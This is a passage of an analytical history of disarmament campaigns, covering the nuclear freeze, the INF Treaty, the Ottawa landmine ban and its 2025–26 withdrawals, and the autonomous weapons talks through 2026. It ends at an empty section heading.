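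Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a freeze resolution in March 1982, well before Forsberg wanted the issue in Congress. In August the House of Representatives rejected the freeze by 204 votes to 202, in favour of a rival resolution backed by the White House. In May 1983, after Democratic gains in the midterm elections, the House passed a freeze by 278 to 149. By then members had added so many qualifications that Cortright calls the text muddled and contradictory. The resolution was not binding, and the Senate rejected its own version.

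A funding vote did more in December 1982, when Congress refused to pay for immediate production of the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Cockburn and Ridgeway wrote in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (1983) that no modern president had lost a vote on a major weapon before. The vote only delayed the missile, but after years of lobbying Congress cut the planned number from 200 to 50. The freeze campaign does not deserve all the credit, because a separate coalition led the lobbying against the MX, and people in Utah and Nevada had their own reasons to oppose a plan to move the missiles around their states.

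### The missiles in Europe

The events that led to the European protests began in the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union started to replace its old medium-range missiles with the SS-20. The old missiles were inaccurate and slow to prepare for launch. The SS-20 carried several warheads and moved by road, so it was harder to find and destroy. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) explains that American officials considered their existing forces an adequate response, but their European allies did not.

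In December 1979 NATO adopted the dual-track decision. It would prepare to station American cruise and Pershing II missiles in five European countries while the United States negotiated with the Soviet Union for the lowest possible number of missiles on both sides. This was a conditional commitment by governments, because the number of missiles NATO deployed would depend on what the Soviet Union agreed to give up.

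Many Europeans saw only that their countries were about to become targets. In April 1980 a group of British intellectuals, including the historian E. P. Thompson and the researcher Mary Kaldor, launched an appeal for European Nuclear Disarmament, or END. They wanted all nuclear weapons out of Europe, including the Soviet SS-20s. Others asked less of Moscow. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament wanted Britain to give up its own weapons whatever other countries did. About 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn on 10 October 1981. That autumn, women set up a camp outside Greenham Common, a British air base due to receive cruise missiles, and stayed for years. By the autumn of 1983, when the first missiles were due, an estimated five million people were taking part in antinuclear demonstrations in Europe and elsewhere.

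Independent groups also appeared in the Soviet bloc, but they were tiny. In June 1982 a few Muscovites founded a group to establish trust between the United States and the Soviet Union. Within months the authorities had confined one of its founders, the artist Sergei Batovrin, to a psychiatric hospital. In East Germany, young people connected with the Protestant churches wore badges reading "Swords into Ploughshares" until the police began to remove them. The official Soviet peace committee supported Western protests against NATO's missiles. END's activists sought out the independent groups and publicized their treatment, but Soviet leaders could not be voted out over the SS-20.

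### Deployment and the election of 1984

The protests did not stop the missile deployment. West German voters in March 1983 and British voters in June returned governments that supported it, though many other issues also influenced both elections. The West German parliament gave its final approval on 22 November, and the first missiles reached Europe that month. The Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva negotiations on 23 November.

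The freeze campaign did no better in elections. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and their candidate, Walter Mondale, lost 49 of the 50 states. Reagan never negotiated a freeze. Maar blames the campaign's decline partly on politicians who used its popularity while weakening its proposal, and partly on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which Reagan announced in March 1983. By promising a shield that would make nuclear missiles useless, Reagan could present himself as the one who would end the nuclear danger.

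Reagan had also changed his tone. Randy Kehler, the campaign's first coordinator, remarked that the Reagan who won in 1984 was promising moderation and negotiations, unlike the candidate of 1980. This makes it hard to judge the movement's strength by the election, because if the campaign pushed Reagan towards a more popular position, it also helped him avoid losing votes. Cortright thinks Maar exaggerates the damage and points out that the membership of SANE and other groups kept rising after 1984. But the press lost interest after 1983, and by the late 1980s the freeze campaign had largely disappeared from public view.

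### Three explanations for the INF Treaty

The treaty came four years after the protests peaked. Under it, the two countries destroyed 2,692 ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, 1,846 of them Soviet. Wittner attributes this outcome mainly to the movement. Others credit NATO's determination to deploy its missiles, or the change in Soviet policy under Mikhail Gorbachev. Some combine these causes. Freeman argues in *Dreams for a Decade* that campaigners and leaders who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons together moved the superpowers from limiting their arsenals to reducing them. The dates of the main decisions help distinguish between these explanations.

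The first decision was the American return to the talks. Early in 1981 Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether to negotiate. The national security adviser, Richard Allen, considered the European demands for talks blackmail. In May, after a visit from the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, Reagan promised to give negotiation and deployment equal weight. He later recalled that his secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had wanted talks partly because support for unilateral disarmament was growing in West Germany and elsewhere in Europe. The American freeze campaign had held its first national conference only two months earlier, so it can have had little influence on Reagan's promise. European opinion mattered because it worried allied governments, though NATO had already promised talks in 1979.

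Six months later, on 18 November 1981, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would not deploy its intermediate-range missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. The evidence that the movement influenced this proposal is unusually direct. According to Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Reagan said the proposal came out of "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", where thousands were protesting. Robert McFarlane, who later became national security adviser, called it the key to dealing with criticism in the streets. The speech was timed for European audiences. That evening Richard Burt of the State Department told Mary Kaldor that the idea came from her movement's banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20".

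The officials behind the zero option did not mean to give the protesters what they wanted. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who had pressed for it, was in no hurry to reach an agreement. Thomas Graham of the US arms control agency said that Washington chose it because it thought the Soviets would never accept it, so deployment could go ahead. Haig also expected the Soviets to refuse, and he objected because he wanted a proposal that could lead to a deal.

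Granieri, in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, thinks this account leaves out Reagan himself. Reagan detested nuclear weapons, and in Granieri's view he sincerely believed that building up American forces would make it possible to negotiate them away. When Haig suggested aiming for the lowest possible number of missiles, Reagan sided with those who wanted zero. But in October 1981, three days after the Bonn demonstration, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, also told the National Security Council that a bold plan might be needed "to capture world opinion". So although Reagan liked the zero option because of his own beliefs, the protests help explain why his administration offered it when it did, and why officials who disliked arms control went along with it.

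The protests also made the zero option harder to withdraw. A 1983 Defense Department paper argued for keeping it because it gave European opponents of the missiles a stake in the negotiations. By the time Moscow was willing to accept the offer, the United States had publicly recommended it for years.

In the United States, the best evidence of the campaign's influence concerns what Reagan said. On 16 April 1982 a White House aide, Red Cavaney, warned that the freeze movement would be very hard to neutralize and advised against ridiculing its supporters. The next day Reagan declared on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters against nuclear war that he was with them. Another aide, James Cicconi, wanted the administration to adopt the word "freeze" to win over part of the movement. Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation*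 (1998) argues that protest can lead governments to seek cooperation with a rival. It reports White House communications director David Gergen's recollection that many in the administration saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of its defence programme.

These documents show that the White House took the campaign seriously, but most of them concern how to defeat it. Reagan's private remarks are better evidence that his policy was also changing. In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue he might go to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner reads this as a response to the protests. Other historians point to the coming election and to a NATO exercise that November, which some Soviet leaders may have mistaken for preparations for an attack. All of these would have pushed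 Reagan the same way, so we can't tell from his remark which mattered most.

The case for Western military strength rests on the Geneva negotiations. Bohlen and colleagues report that most analysts thought Moscow had little interest in a deal from 1981 to 1983, because it hoped that public opposition in the five host countries would stop the missiles without Soviet concessions. Once deployment went ahead, the Soviet Union had to offer something in return for their removal. Griffith (2025) makes the same point against Freeman in a review of *Dreams for a Decade*, arguing that the United States traded away missiles that the freeze campaign had tried to stop it from deploying.

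The timing of the Soviet return to negotiations strongly supports this explanation. The Soviet government agreed to return in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took power. By then the missiles were arriving, the protests had shrunk, and staying away had gained Moscow nothing. But the Soviets also badly wanted to limit SDI, so the missiles in Europe were not their only reason to return.

Strength alone cannot explain the treaty's terms, however. Andropov had faced the same missiles and walked out of the talks. Bohlen and colleagues, who give NATO's firmness much of the credit, also say that Gorbachev questioned why a country with a failing economy was spending so much on its military. At first he refused to give up the missiles unless Reagan accepted limits on SDI, and their summit at Reykjavik in October 1986 failed over this. On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the condition and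 offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. He then gave up one demand after another until the two sides had reached something close to the American proposal of 1981. Reagan also had reasons to close the deal. His administration was by then weaker at home, and he wanted to end his presidency with a success.

Wittner answers that the movement had influenced Gorbachev too. Gorbachev often met Western campaigners, and he told the *Washington Post* in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations and of physicians' and scientists' movements. But he was courting Western opinion, so he had good reason to say this whether or not it was true.

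Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) offers more specific evidence by tracing contacts between Western scientists and physicians and Soviet colleagues who could advise the leadership, such as the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov. The Soviet system gave few outsiders access to its leaders, but a receptive leader could quickly turn an idea into policy without having to get past a legislature or a hostile press. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States. The following summer he let a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. In February 1987, two weeks before Gorbachev separated the missile talks from SDI, the physicist Andrei Sakharov told a forum in Moscow that arms reductions should not wait for a settlement on SDI.

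These scientists seem to have influenced Gorbachev's methods more than his desire to cut military spending. The Reagan administration did not join the test halt, and Gorbachev ended it after 18 months. Still, the scientists' work shows how outsiders could affect a government that no protest movement could punish. Mass protest in the West probably helped them gain access to Soviet officials by giving those officials a reason to cultivate peace organisations.

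Gorbachev therefore mostly determined the treaty's timing, and NATO's missiles gave him something to gain by agreeing. The movement contributed most clearly to the American offer. The protesters had rejected the missiles on both sides before the US government adopted that position, which it did not expect to have to honour. Without the movement, the two sides might well have reached an agreement once Gorbachev was in power, but quite possibly one with equal limits, which NATO had originally asked for and was still prepared to accept.

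### The charge of weakening only one side

Reagan and his supporters said throughout that the movement helped Moscow. In November 1982 he told a press conference that "foreign agents" had helped start the freeze campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had reported no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated the campaign. An FBI report released the following March reached the same conclusion.

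A more serious charge was that the campaigns helped the Soviet Union even if they did not take its orders. Campaigners could answer that they were not asking the West to disarm alone. The freeze proposal applied equally to both superpowers. European Nuclear Disarmament (END) opposed the Soviet SS-20 missile by name and defended independent activists in the East, which strained its relations with the official Soviet peace committee.

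But people could press these demands freely only in the West. Bohlen and colleagues' account suggests that Soviet leaders therefore had less reason to compromise while they thought protesters might stop the American missiles for them. A freeze in 1982 would also have been uneven within Europe, because it would have left the SS-20s in place and kept out the American missiles that NATO later traded for their removal. Forsberg's argument about equality held for the two arsenals as a whole, but much less well for these missiles.

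The protests harmed the Western position only temporarily, because they failed to stop deployment. If the movement had stopped deployment in 1983, the Soviet Union might have kept its missiles at least until Gorbachev came to power, and perhaps longer. The protests also helped the West in one respect, by making a policy of deployment without talks much harder to sustain. European governments needed to convince anxious voters that they had tried to negotiate, and Bohlen and colleagues say that the search for an agreement was essential to keeping the allies committed to deployment.

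Before 1985 the Soviet Union behaved much like state B in the two-player example when only A has a movement. Gorbachev then came to see the arms race as a burden and a danger to his own country, and Western protest became useful to him. Meyer credits the movement with reviving arms control under Reagan, and argues that this revival gave Gorbachev room to pursue his reforms. Western campaigners in 1980 could not have counted on such a leader coming to power.

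### The end of the INF Treaty and New START

The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed all the missiles covered by the INF Treaty by 1991, the year they also signed START I, their first treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. The INF Treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of developing a missile that violated it. Anderson and Nelson (2019), in *The INF Treaty*, agree that Russia's violation set off the crisis but trace the deeper problem to changes the treaty could not accommodate, such as the buildup of missiles of the same ranges by countries it did not limit. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note, and no treaty replaced it.

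Neither loss set off protests comparable to those of the 1980s. The freeze campaign had merged with SANE in 1987 to form Peace Action, which still exists, but the public was paying little attention. In August 2023, with a film about Robert Oppenheimer in cinemas, activists marched to a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that makes parts for nuclear weapons. Meyer could make out only a couple of dozen people in their photographs. In 2022, Cortright thought that Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine might revive public concern.

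Most of the reductions have outlasted the treaties. The world now has about 12,000 nuclear weapons, less than a quarter of what the two superpowers alone had in 1980. But the superpowers never agreed to the general halt in production that Forsberg had asked for. Reflecting on the 30th anniversary of the New York rally, the Foreign Policy Association observed that people lost sight of this goal once Reagan took up disarmament. The INF Treaty did ban the production and testing of the missiles it covered, but only while it was in force. On 18 August 2019, 16 days after leaving the treaty, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range it had prohibited.

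## The landmine ban and other treaties made without the great powers

The test-ban and freeze campaigns needed the superpowers to agree with each other, but the campaign against antipersonnel landmines did not. When the great powers refused to ban the weapon, campaigners and a group of smaller states wrote the Ottawa Convention of 1997 without them. The treaty had 162 parties in November 2026, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it, and five of Russia's neighbours left it in the winter of 2025–26.

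### From counting injuries to writing a treaty

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, which may happen decades after the war has ended. Most victims are civilians. In October 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Mines Advisory Group, founded a joint campaign for a complete ban. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) stresses these groups' practical experience. Some cleared mines and others fitted artificial limbs, so they knew where the mines were and whom they had injured.

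The campaigners also challenged the military case for mines. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts that found none in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. That April, 15 retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, told President Clinton publicly that a ban would be militarily responsible. If mines have little military value, a government loses little by giving them up, even if its neighbours keep theirs. The campaign could therefore ask each state to give up its mines unilaterally, which few governments would have considered for nuclear missiles.

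Governments first took up the problem of landmines in a review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The review worked by consensus, so any participant could block a proposal. The review opened in Vienna in September 1995, broke up without agreement on mines, and ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996 with an amended protocol restricting them. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to self-destruct after a time, and all antipersonnel mines had to be detectable. Armies could still lay long-lived mines by hand if they marked and guarded the minefields.

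By then some governments wanted a complete ban, and Canada invited them to Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised most of his guests by asking them to come back and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Austria supplied a draft, and Norway hosted the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997. The rules let two thirds of the states adopt a text if they could not all agree. The United States joined the talks and asked for exceptions for Korea and for its antipersonnel mines packed with antitank mines. The other delegations refused, and the United States withdrew. The remaining delegations adopted the treaty on 18 September, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa on 3 December, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation.

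Under consensus, the most reluctant power decides how strong a text can be. Moving to a forum with a two-thirds rule prevented this, but the drawback was that a power unable to weaken the text could stay away instead. Egypt and Iran still complain that the negotiations took place outside the United Nations.

Each party must immediately stop using, making and trading antipersonnel mines, destroy its stocks within four years and clear its land within ten. These duties apply regardless of what other states do. A party may withdraw on six months' notice, but not during an armed conflict. The ban leaves out antivehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off by remote control, so armies kept some substitutes.

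The treaty also has no routine inspections. Instead, the campaign has published a report every year since 1999 on who has laid, made or sold mines, based on public information. This works better for mines than it would for most weapons, because governments find it hard to hide the victims or the devices. But because the campaign does this monitoring, much of the evidence for the treaty's success comes from the people who campaigned for it.

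### Results in numbers

The treaty's clearest result is the destruction of stockpiles. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 157 of the 162 parties report having none in stock. Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks they should have destroyed by 2008 and 2010. Since the treaty entered into force in 1999, 32 parties have cleared all the minefields they knew of, most recently Oman in 2025 and Croatia in March 2026.

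More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines, and about 40 stopped. Trade nearly disappeared, and between 1999 and late 2024 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines could not conclusively document any transfer between states. It credits this partly to the stigma the treaty created, but dates the halt in trade to the mid-1990s, before the treaty existed. The campaign may have helped bring about the halt, which the treaty may then have helped sustain.

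Casualties are harder to interpret. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives fell from roughly 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, then climbed above 9,000 in 2016 as wars spread in the Middle East. There were 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020. Common Dreams' *'Truly Barbaric'* gives a total of 165,724 for 1999 to 2024, or about 6,400 a year, so 2025 was slightly worse than average. Early counts missed more victims than later ones, so the true improvement since the 1990s is probably larger than these figures show. Several of the most heavily mined countries also stopped fighting in those years and would have become safer even without a treaty.

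Half of the casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the treaty. In Myanmar both the army and its opponents lay mines. Armed groups also build their own. In 2024 improvised mines killed or injured 2,077 people worldwide, compared with 1,540 for factory-made antipersonnel mines. A treaty between governments has little influence over such groups, although the campaign asks them to respect the ban too.

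### Effects on states that did not sign

Campaigners hoped that stigma would restrain the great powers even if they never joined. The record differs between the three.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of antipersonnel mines | One munition since 1991, in Afghanistan in 2002 | Extensive in Ukraine since 2022 | None reported in 2024–2025 |
| Production | None since 1997, but permitted again | Continues | Not known to be active, but not ruled out |
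| Exports | Halted in 1992, resumed for Ukraine in 2024 | Formal moratorium | Formal moratorium |
| Stockpile | 3 million | 26.5 million | "Less than" 5 million |

The American record is weaker evidence for stigma than campaigners have suggested. Amnesty International USA, protesting against a looser policy in 2020, argued that the United States had in practice kept to much of the treaty for decades. But American forces had largely stopped using mines in 1991, and the halt in exports dates from 23 October 1992, the month the campaign began. In Afghanistan and Iraq, American troops were mostly moving through territory and being attacked with improvised mines, so they had little use for minefields of their own.

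Later US presidents adjusted their policies to the landmine treaty even though the country had rejected it, which is better evidence of the treaty's influence. In 2014 Barack Obama ended production of antipersonnel mines and limited their use to Korea. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* recounts that Donald Trump reversed this policy in January 2020. Joe Biden restored most of it in June 2022. The stigma therefore influenced Obama and Biden, but it did not stop Trump from reversing the policy or Biden from sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in November 2024, five days before the treaty's parties met for a major review conference.

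In December 2025 a Department of War (2025) memorandum removed the geographic limits and let regional commanders authorise the use of mines. American forces may still use only mines that destroy themselves within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates them. This restriction goes somewhat further than the 1996 protocol but rests on the same distinction between long-lived and short-lived mines. The longest-lasting American limit thus owes more to the consensus talks that campaigners abandoned than to the Ottawa Convention. In March 2026, during the American and Israeli war on Iran, photographs from near Shiraz appeared to show mines from an American air-dropped system. Experts quoted in Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons'* identified antitank mines, which the convention does not ban, and saw no antipersonnel ones.

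Stigma has done little to restrain Russia. Its forces have laid at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine, some of them made as recently as 2021. For decades Russia abstained in the annual United Nations vote supporting the treaty, and in 2024 it cast the only vote against. China has fought no major war since 1997, so its apparent restraint has never been seriously tested.

A widely quoted figure exaggerates how much states outside the treaty have reduced their stocks. It has their combined total falling from about 160 million mines in 1999 to fewer than 50 million. Nearly all of that drop comes from China, which the campaign once estimated to hold 110 million. In 2014 China told the campaign it had fewer than five million. Nobody has shown that China destroyed the difference, and the first estimate may have been wrong.

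The stigma against landmines is easier to see in how governments talk. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their disputed border. Both countries are parties to the mine ban treaty, and Cambodia denied the charge rather than defending the use of mines. Ukraine told the other parties in April 2025 that it did not produce antipersonnel mines, while Ukrainian groups were openly raising money online to make them with 3D printers. In 2015 the Russian designers of a new mine with a seismic sensor claimed that it could tell soldiers from civilians by their footsteps. These statements suggest that governments expect to be blamed for using mines, though an army under attack may use them anyway.

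### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Campaigners used the same method against cluster munitions, which are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter many smaller explosives. Some of the smaller explosives fail to go off and lie on the ground like mines. Israel fired large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon in 2006. When talks under the 1980 convention stalled again, Norway opened separate negotiations, and governments adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. More than 100 states have joined, but not the United States, Russia or China. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in the war in Ukraine, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the ban.

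The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which started in 2007, modeled itself on the landmine campaign. It talked less about deterrence and more about what a nuclear explosion does to people, and it worked with non-nuclear states such as Austria and Mexico. The campaign and these states took the proposed ban to a United Nations conference that could decide by vote. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and only the Netherlands voted against it. The treaty entered into force in 2021 and has more than 70 parties.

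None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the conference, and none has joined the treaty. Nearly all its parties had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, so joining required little change from them. Supporters expect the stigma to build slowly, through banks that stop financing weapons makers and allies that become uneasy about American protection. Nobody has yet shown that the treaty led a nuclear-armed state to give up a weapon. The military argument that helped against landmines is much weaker against nuclear weapons, because the governments that own them believe their survival may depend on them. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have since tried to follow the landmine model too.

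### The withdrawals of 2025–2026

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention. They said that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". On 1 April Finland's prime minister announced that Finland also intended to leave. He said it faced no immediate military threat but wanted to be able to prepare for changes. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June and on 27 December became the first states ever to leave the convention. Finland's withdrawal took effect on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

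Ukraine could not lawfully withdraw while it was at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty until the war with Russia ended. Its government argued that circumstances had changed fundamentally since it joined, when it was relying on a 1994 promise by Russia, Britain and the United States not to use force against it. The campaign replied that the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances", including during a war that someone else started. The other parties also rejected the suspension at their meeting in December 2025. But Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that they expressed only "regret" over the five withdrawals, and that New Zealand, speaking for itself and four Latin American countries, found this too weak.

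By November 2026, two of the five, Poland and Finland, planned to produce mines on a large scale. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from domestic manufacturers, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), and its officials have suggested exporting some to allies. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* adds that production could begin as early as the end of 2026. That would be the second-largest known stockpile in the world, after Russia's, and more than a quarter of the number of mines destroyed under the treaty. Finland plans to start making a million mines in 2028. Latvia and Lithuania also intend to develop or buy mines.

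### How strong was the stigma?

The withdrawals suggest that stigma restrained these states only while mines were of little use to them. Finland and Poland joined late, in 2012, when a Russian invasion seemed remote. Geography supports this reading. Of the eight parties to the treaty that shared a land border with Russia at the start of 2025, five have left and Ukraine has tried to suspend its obligations. The other two are Norway and Belarus, Russia's ally.

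Defenders of the treaty point to the states that stayed. The campaign's director, Tamar Gabelnick, said that the withdrawals and new production "do not define the treaty", and noted that Lebanon had joined during a conflict. The treaty has more than 160 parties, but most of them face no likely invasion that a minefield would help to stop. Their continued membership shows that the ban is popular, but it is little evidence of how the ban would hold up under threat. Norway and Lebanon are more useful evidence because both have reason to fear a stronger army, though Norway may have less use for mines than Finland does because its border with Russia is short and lies in the far north.

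A better argument for the defenders is that the military value of mines may not have risen. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving the treaty. Their commander said that newer weapons did the job better, that mines worked poorly against mechanised infantry, and that guarding minefields around the clock would take too many soldiers. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that his forces had no current need to withdraw, but his government recommended withdrawal three months later.

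Mines probably did not become much more useful in those three months, but the politics had changed. A new American administration was casting doubt on its commitment to defend Europe, and governments wanted to show Russia and their own voters that they would use every available means. Some of the pressure came from outside government. In Finland, for example, a group of politicians and former officials had launched a citizens' initiative for leaving the treaty. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025), at least 80,000 people across Europe signed a petition against the withdrawals, and more than 100 Nobel laureates objected.

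The generals' advice therefore qualifies the first explanation but doesn't refute it. A government acts on how useful it believes a weapon is, and fear can make a weapon seem more useful even when the government's own officers disagree. The campaign won the argument about military value in the 1990s, when few people in Europe expected a large land war. After 2022 it had to win that argument again, while Ukraine's president was calling American mines "essential" for stopping Russian assaults.

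The ban delayed rearmament. The five states had given up their mines, so they have to rebuild their stocks, and they had to give six months' notice before they could start. As of November 2026, Human Rights Watch did not list any of the five among the countries that had laid new mines.

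## The campaign against autonomous weapons, 2013–2026

In April 2013 a group of non-governmental organisations, some of them veterans of the landmine campaign, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. They wanted governments to ban weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. Such weapons hardly existed yet, and the campaigners wanted a ban before any army came to depend on them. Governments opened talks the following year. By November 2026, when they agreed to continue the talks until 2028, some of these weapons had reached the battlefield.

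### Where to draw the line

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without further human action. After a person activates it, its software compares what its sensors detect with a preset description of the target. The person may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone whose pilot watches a video feed and decides when to fire is not autonomous in this sense. Autonomous weapons also do not need AI. For decades, warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and even a landmine fits a literal reading of the definition.

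The hard cases lie in between. Suppose a soldier picks out a tank on a screen, jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone's software steers it over the last few hundred metres. The soldier chose that tank. If the soldier instead tells the drone to attack any tank it finds within ten kilometres, the soldier chose the type of target and the area, but not the particular tank. The same drone might do either, depending on its software. An inspector would have to examine the software to tell which, and that might reveal far more than whether the state is complying. This is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

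Governments have argued over single words for this reason. The talks take place in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), where an earlier draft definition covered systems that can "select and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes a long dispute over whether to add the word "identify". By December 2025 the draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), read "identify, select, and engage a target". If a system has to perform all three tasks to count, the new definition is narrower, and a government could argue that its weapon falls outside it because an analyst had identified the targets beforehand.

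### From a ban to two sets of rules

Human Rights Watch, which had helped found the landmine campaign, also helped found the campaign against autonomous weapons. That coalition has grown to more than 300 organisations, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

Researchers gave the campaign technical authority. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter from more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They expected such weapons to become cheap and spread easily because building them would require no rare materials. In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies appealed to the governments taking part in the talks. Signatories of a 2018 pledge promised not to help develop or use lethal autonomous weapons. Their commitment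 was unilateral, whereas the 2015 letter had asked governments for coordinated restraint. Some company employees also protested against military AI projects in 2018.

The main demand has shifted from a ban on all autonomous weapons to a ban on some and restrictions on the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross set out the usual proposal in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, published in June 2026. States would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and those that target people directly. They would restrict the rest by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, asks for much the same.

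Of the two prohibitions, the ban on unpredictable weapons would be much easier for armies to accept, because commanders already have good reason to avoid such weapons. Giving up a reliable weapon that hunts enemy soldiers would be harder, because an army that did so might face one that had kept it. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots complained that governments had not even addressed this second kind of weapon in their draft.

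The Red Cross's preferred precedent is the ban on blinding lasers. Governments adopted it in Vienna in October 1995 as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), at a conference that ended without agreement on mines. The protocol prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States, Russia and China, which stayed out of the landmine treaty, all joined.

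The ban was also unusually easy to accept. Armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs, and they had many other ways to disable a soldier. The Red Cross is right that states banned the weapon before its use became widespread, but that might never have happened even without a ban. A government that gave up autonomous targeting would be giving up something its generals want much more than they wanted this weapon.

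### How one state can stop the rest

The autonomous weapons talks also take place under the CCW, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. A single government can therefore block a proposal without persuading anyone or offering an alternative. The others must either weaken the proposal until that government stops objecting or end the meeting without a decision.

The rule covers procedure as well as substance, so a state can hold up a meeting by disputing the agenda or the list of observers. In 2025 the parties shortened their annual meeting and held no general debate. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

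Consensus has the advantage of keeping the main producers in the talks. Each protocol binds only the states that choose to join it, so the United States or Russia could let others negotiate one and then stay out. Their resistance to negotiations suggests that they expect a treaty to harm them even if they never sign, probably through stigma or pressure from allies that do.

In 2013, governments agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts "to discuss the questions" raised by autonomous weapons (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). They held three such meetings from 2014 to 2016, then set up a formal expert group. In 2018, only 26 of the 88 participants supported a complete ban, and Russia, the United States, Japan and Israel were among those that did not. Russia considered existing law sufficient but would have accepted a French and German proposal for a political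 declaration on the role of humans. That proposal also failed (Meduza's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов не получили поддержки в ООН* (2018)).

At the review conference of December 2021, a majority wanted to open negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing them. An American proposal for a voluntary code of conduct attracted little support. The conference gave the experts ten days of meetings in 2022 to consider "possible measures". Fortune (2021) reported that the American representative called this "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out, while Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and spokesman for the campaign, called it "a complete failure".

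In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The CCW parties responded the next month by giving the experts until 2026 to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) alleged that the mandate was made so long to keep the issue away from the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

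The experts produced a text, and by August 2026 more than 70 states said they were ready to use it as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier. But the group's final report also needed consensus, which it reached around midnight on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the result "significantly watered down". American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the draft. Their changes included removing a requirement for a human to check targets set by AI before a strike, according to РБК-Украина's *Россия не сняла возражений*, which relies largely on reporting by the *Guardian*.

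### Votes in the General Assembly

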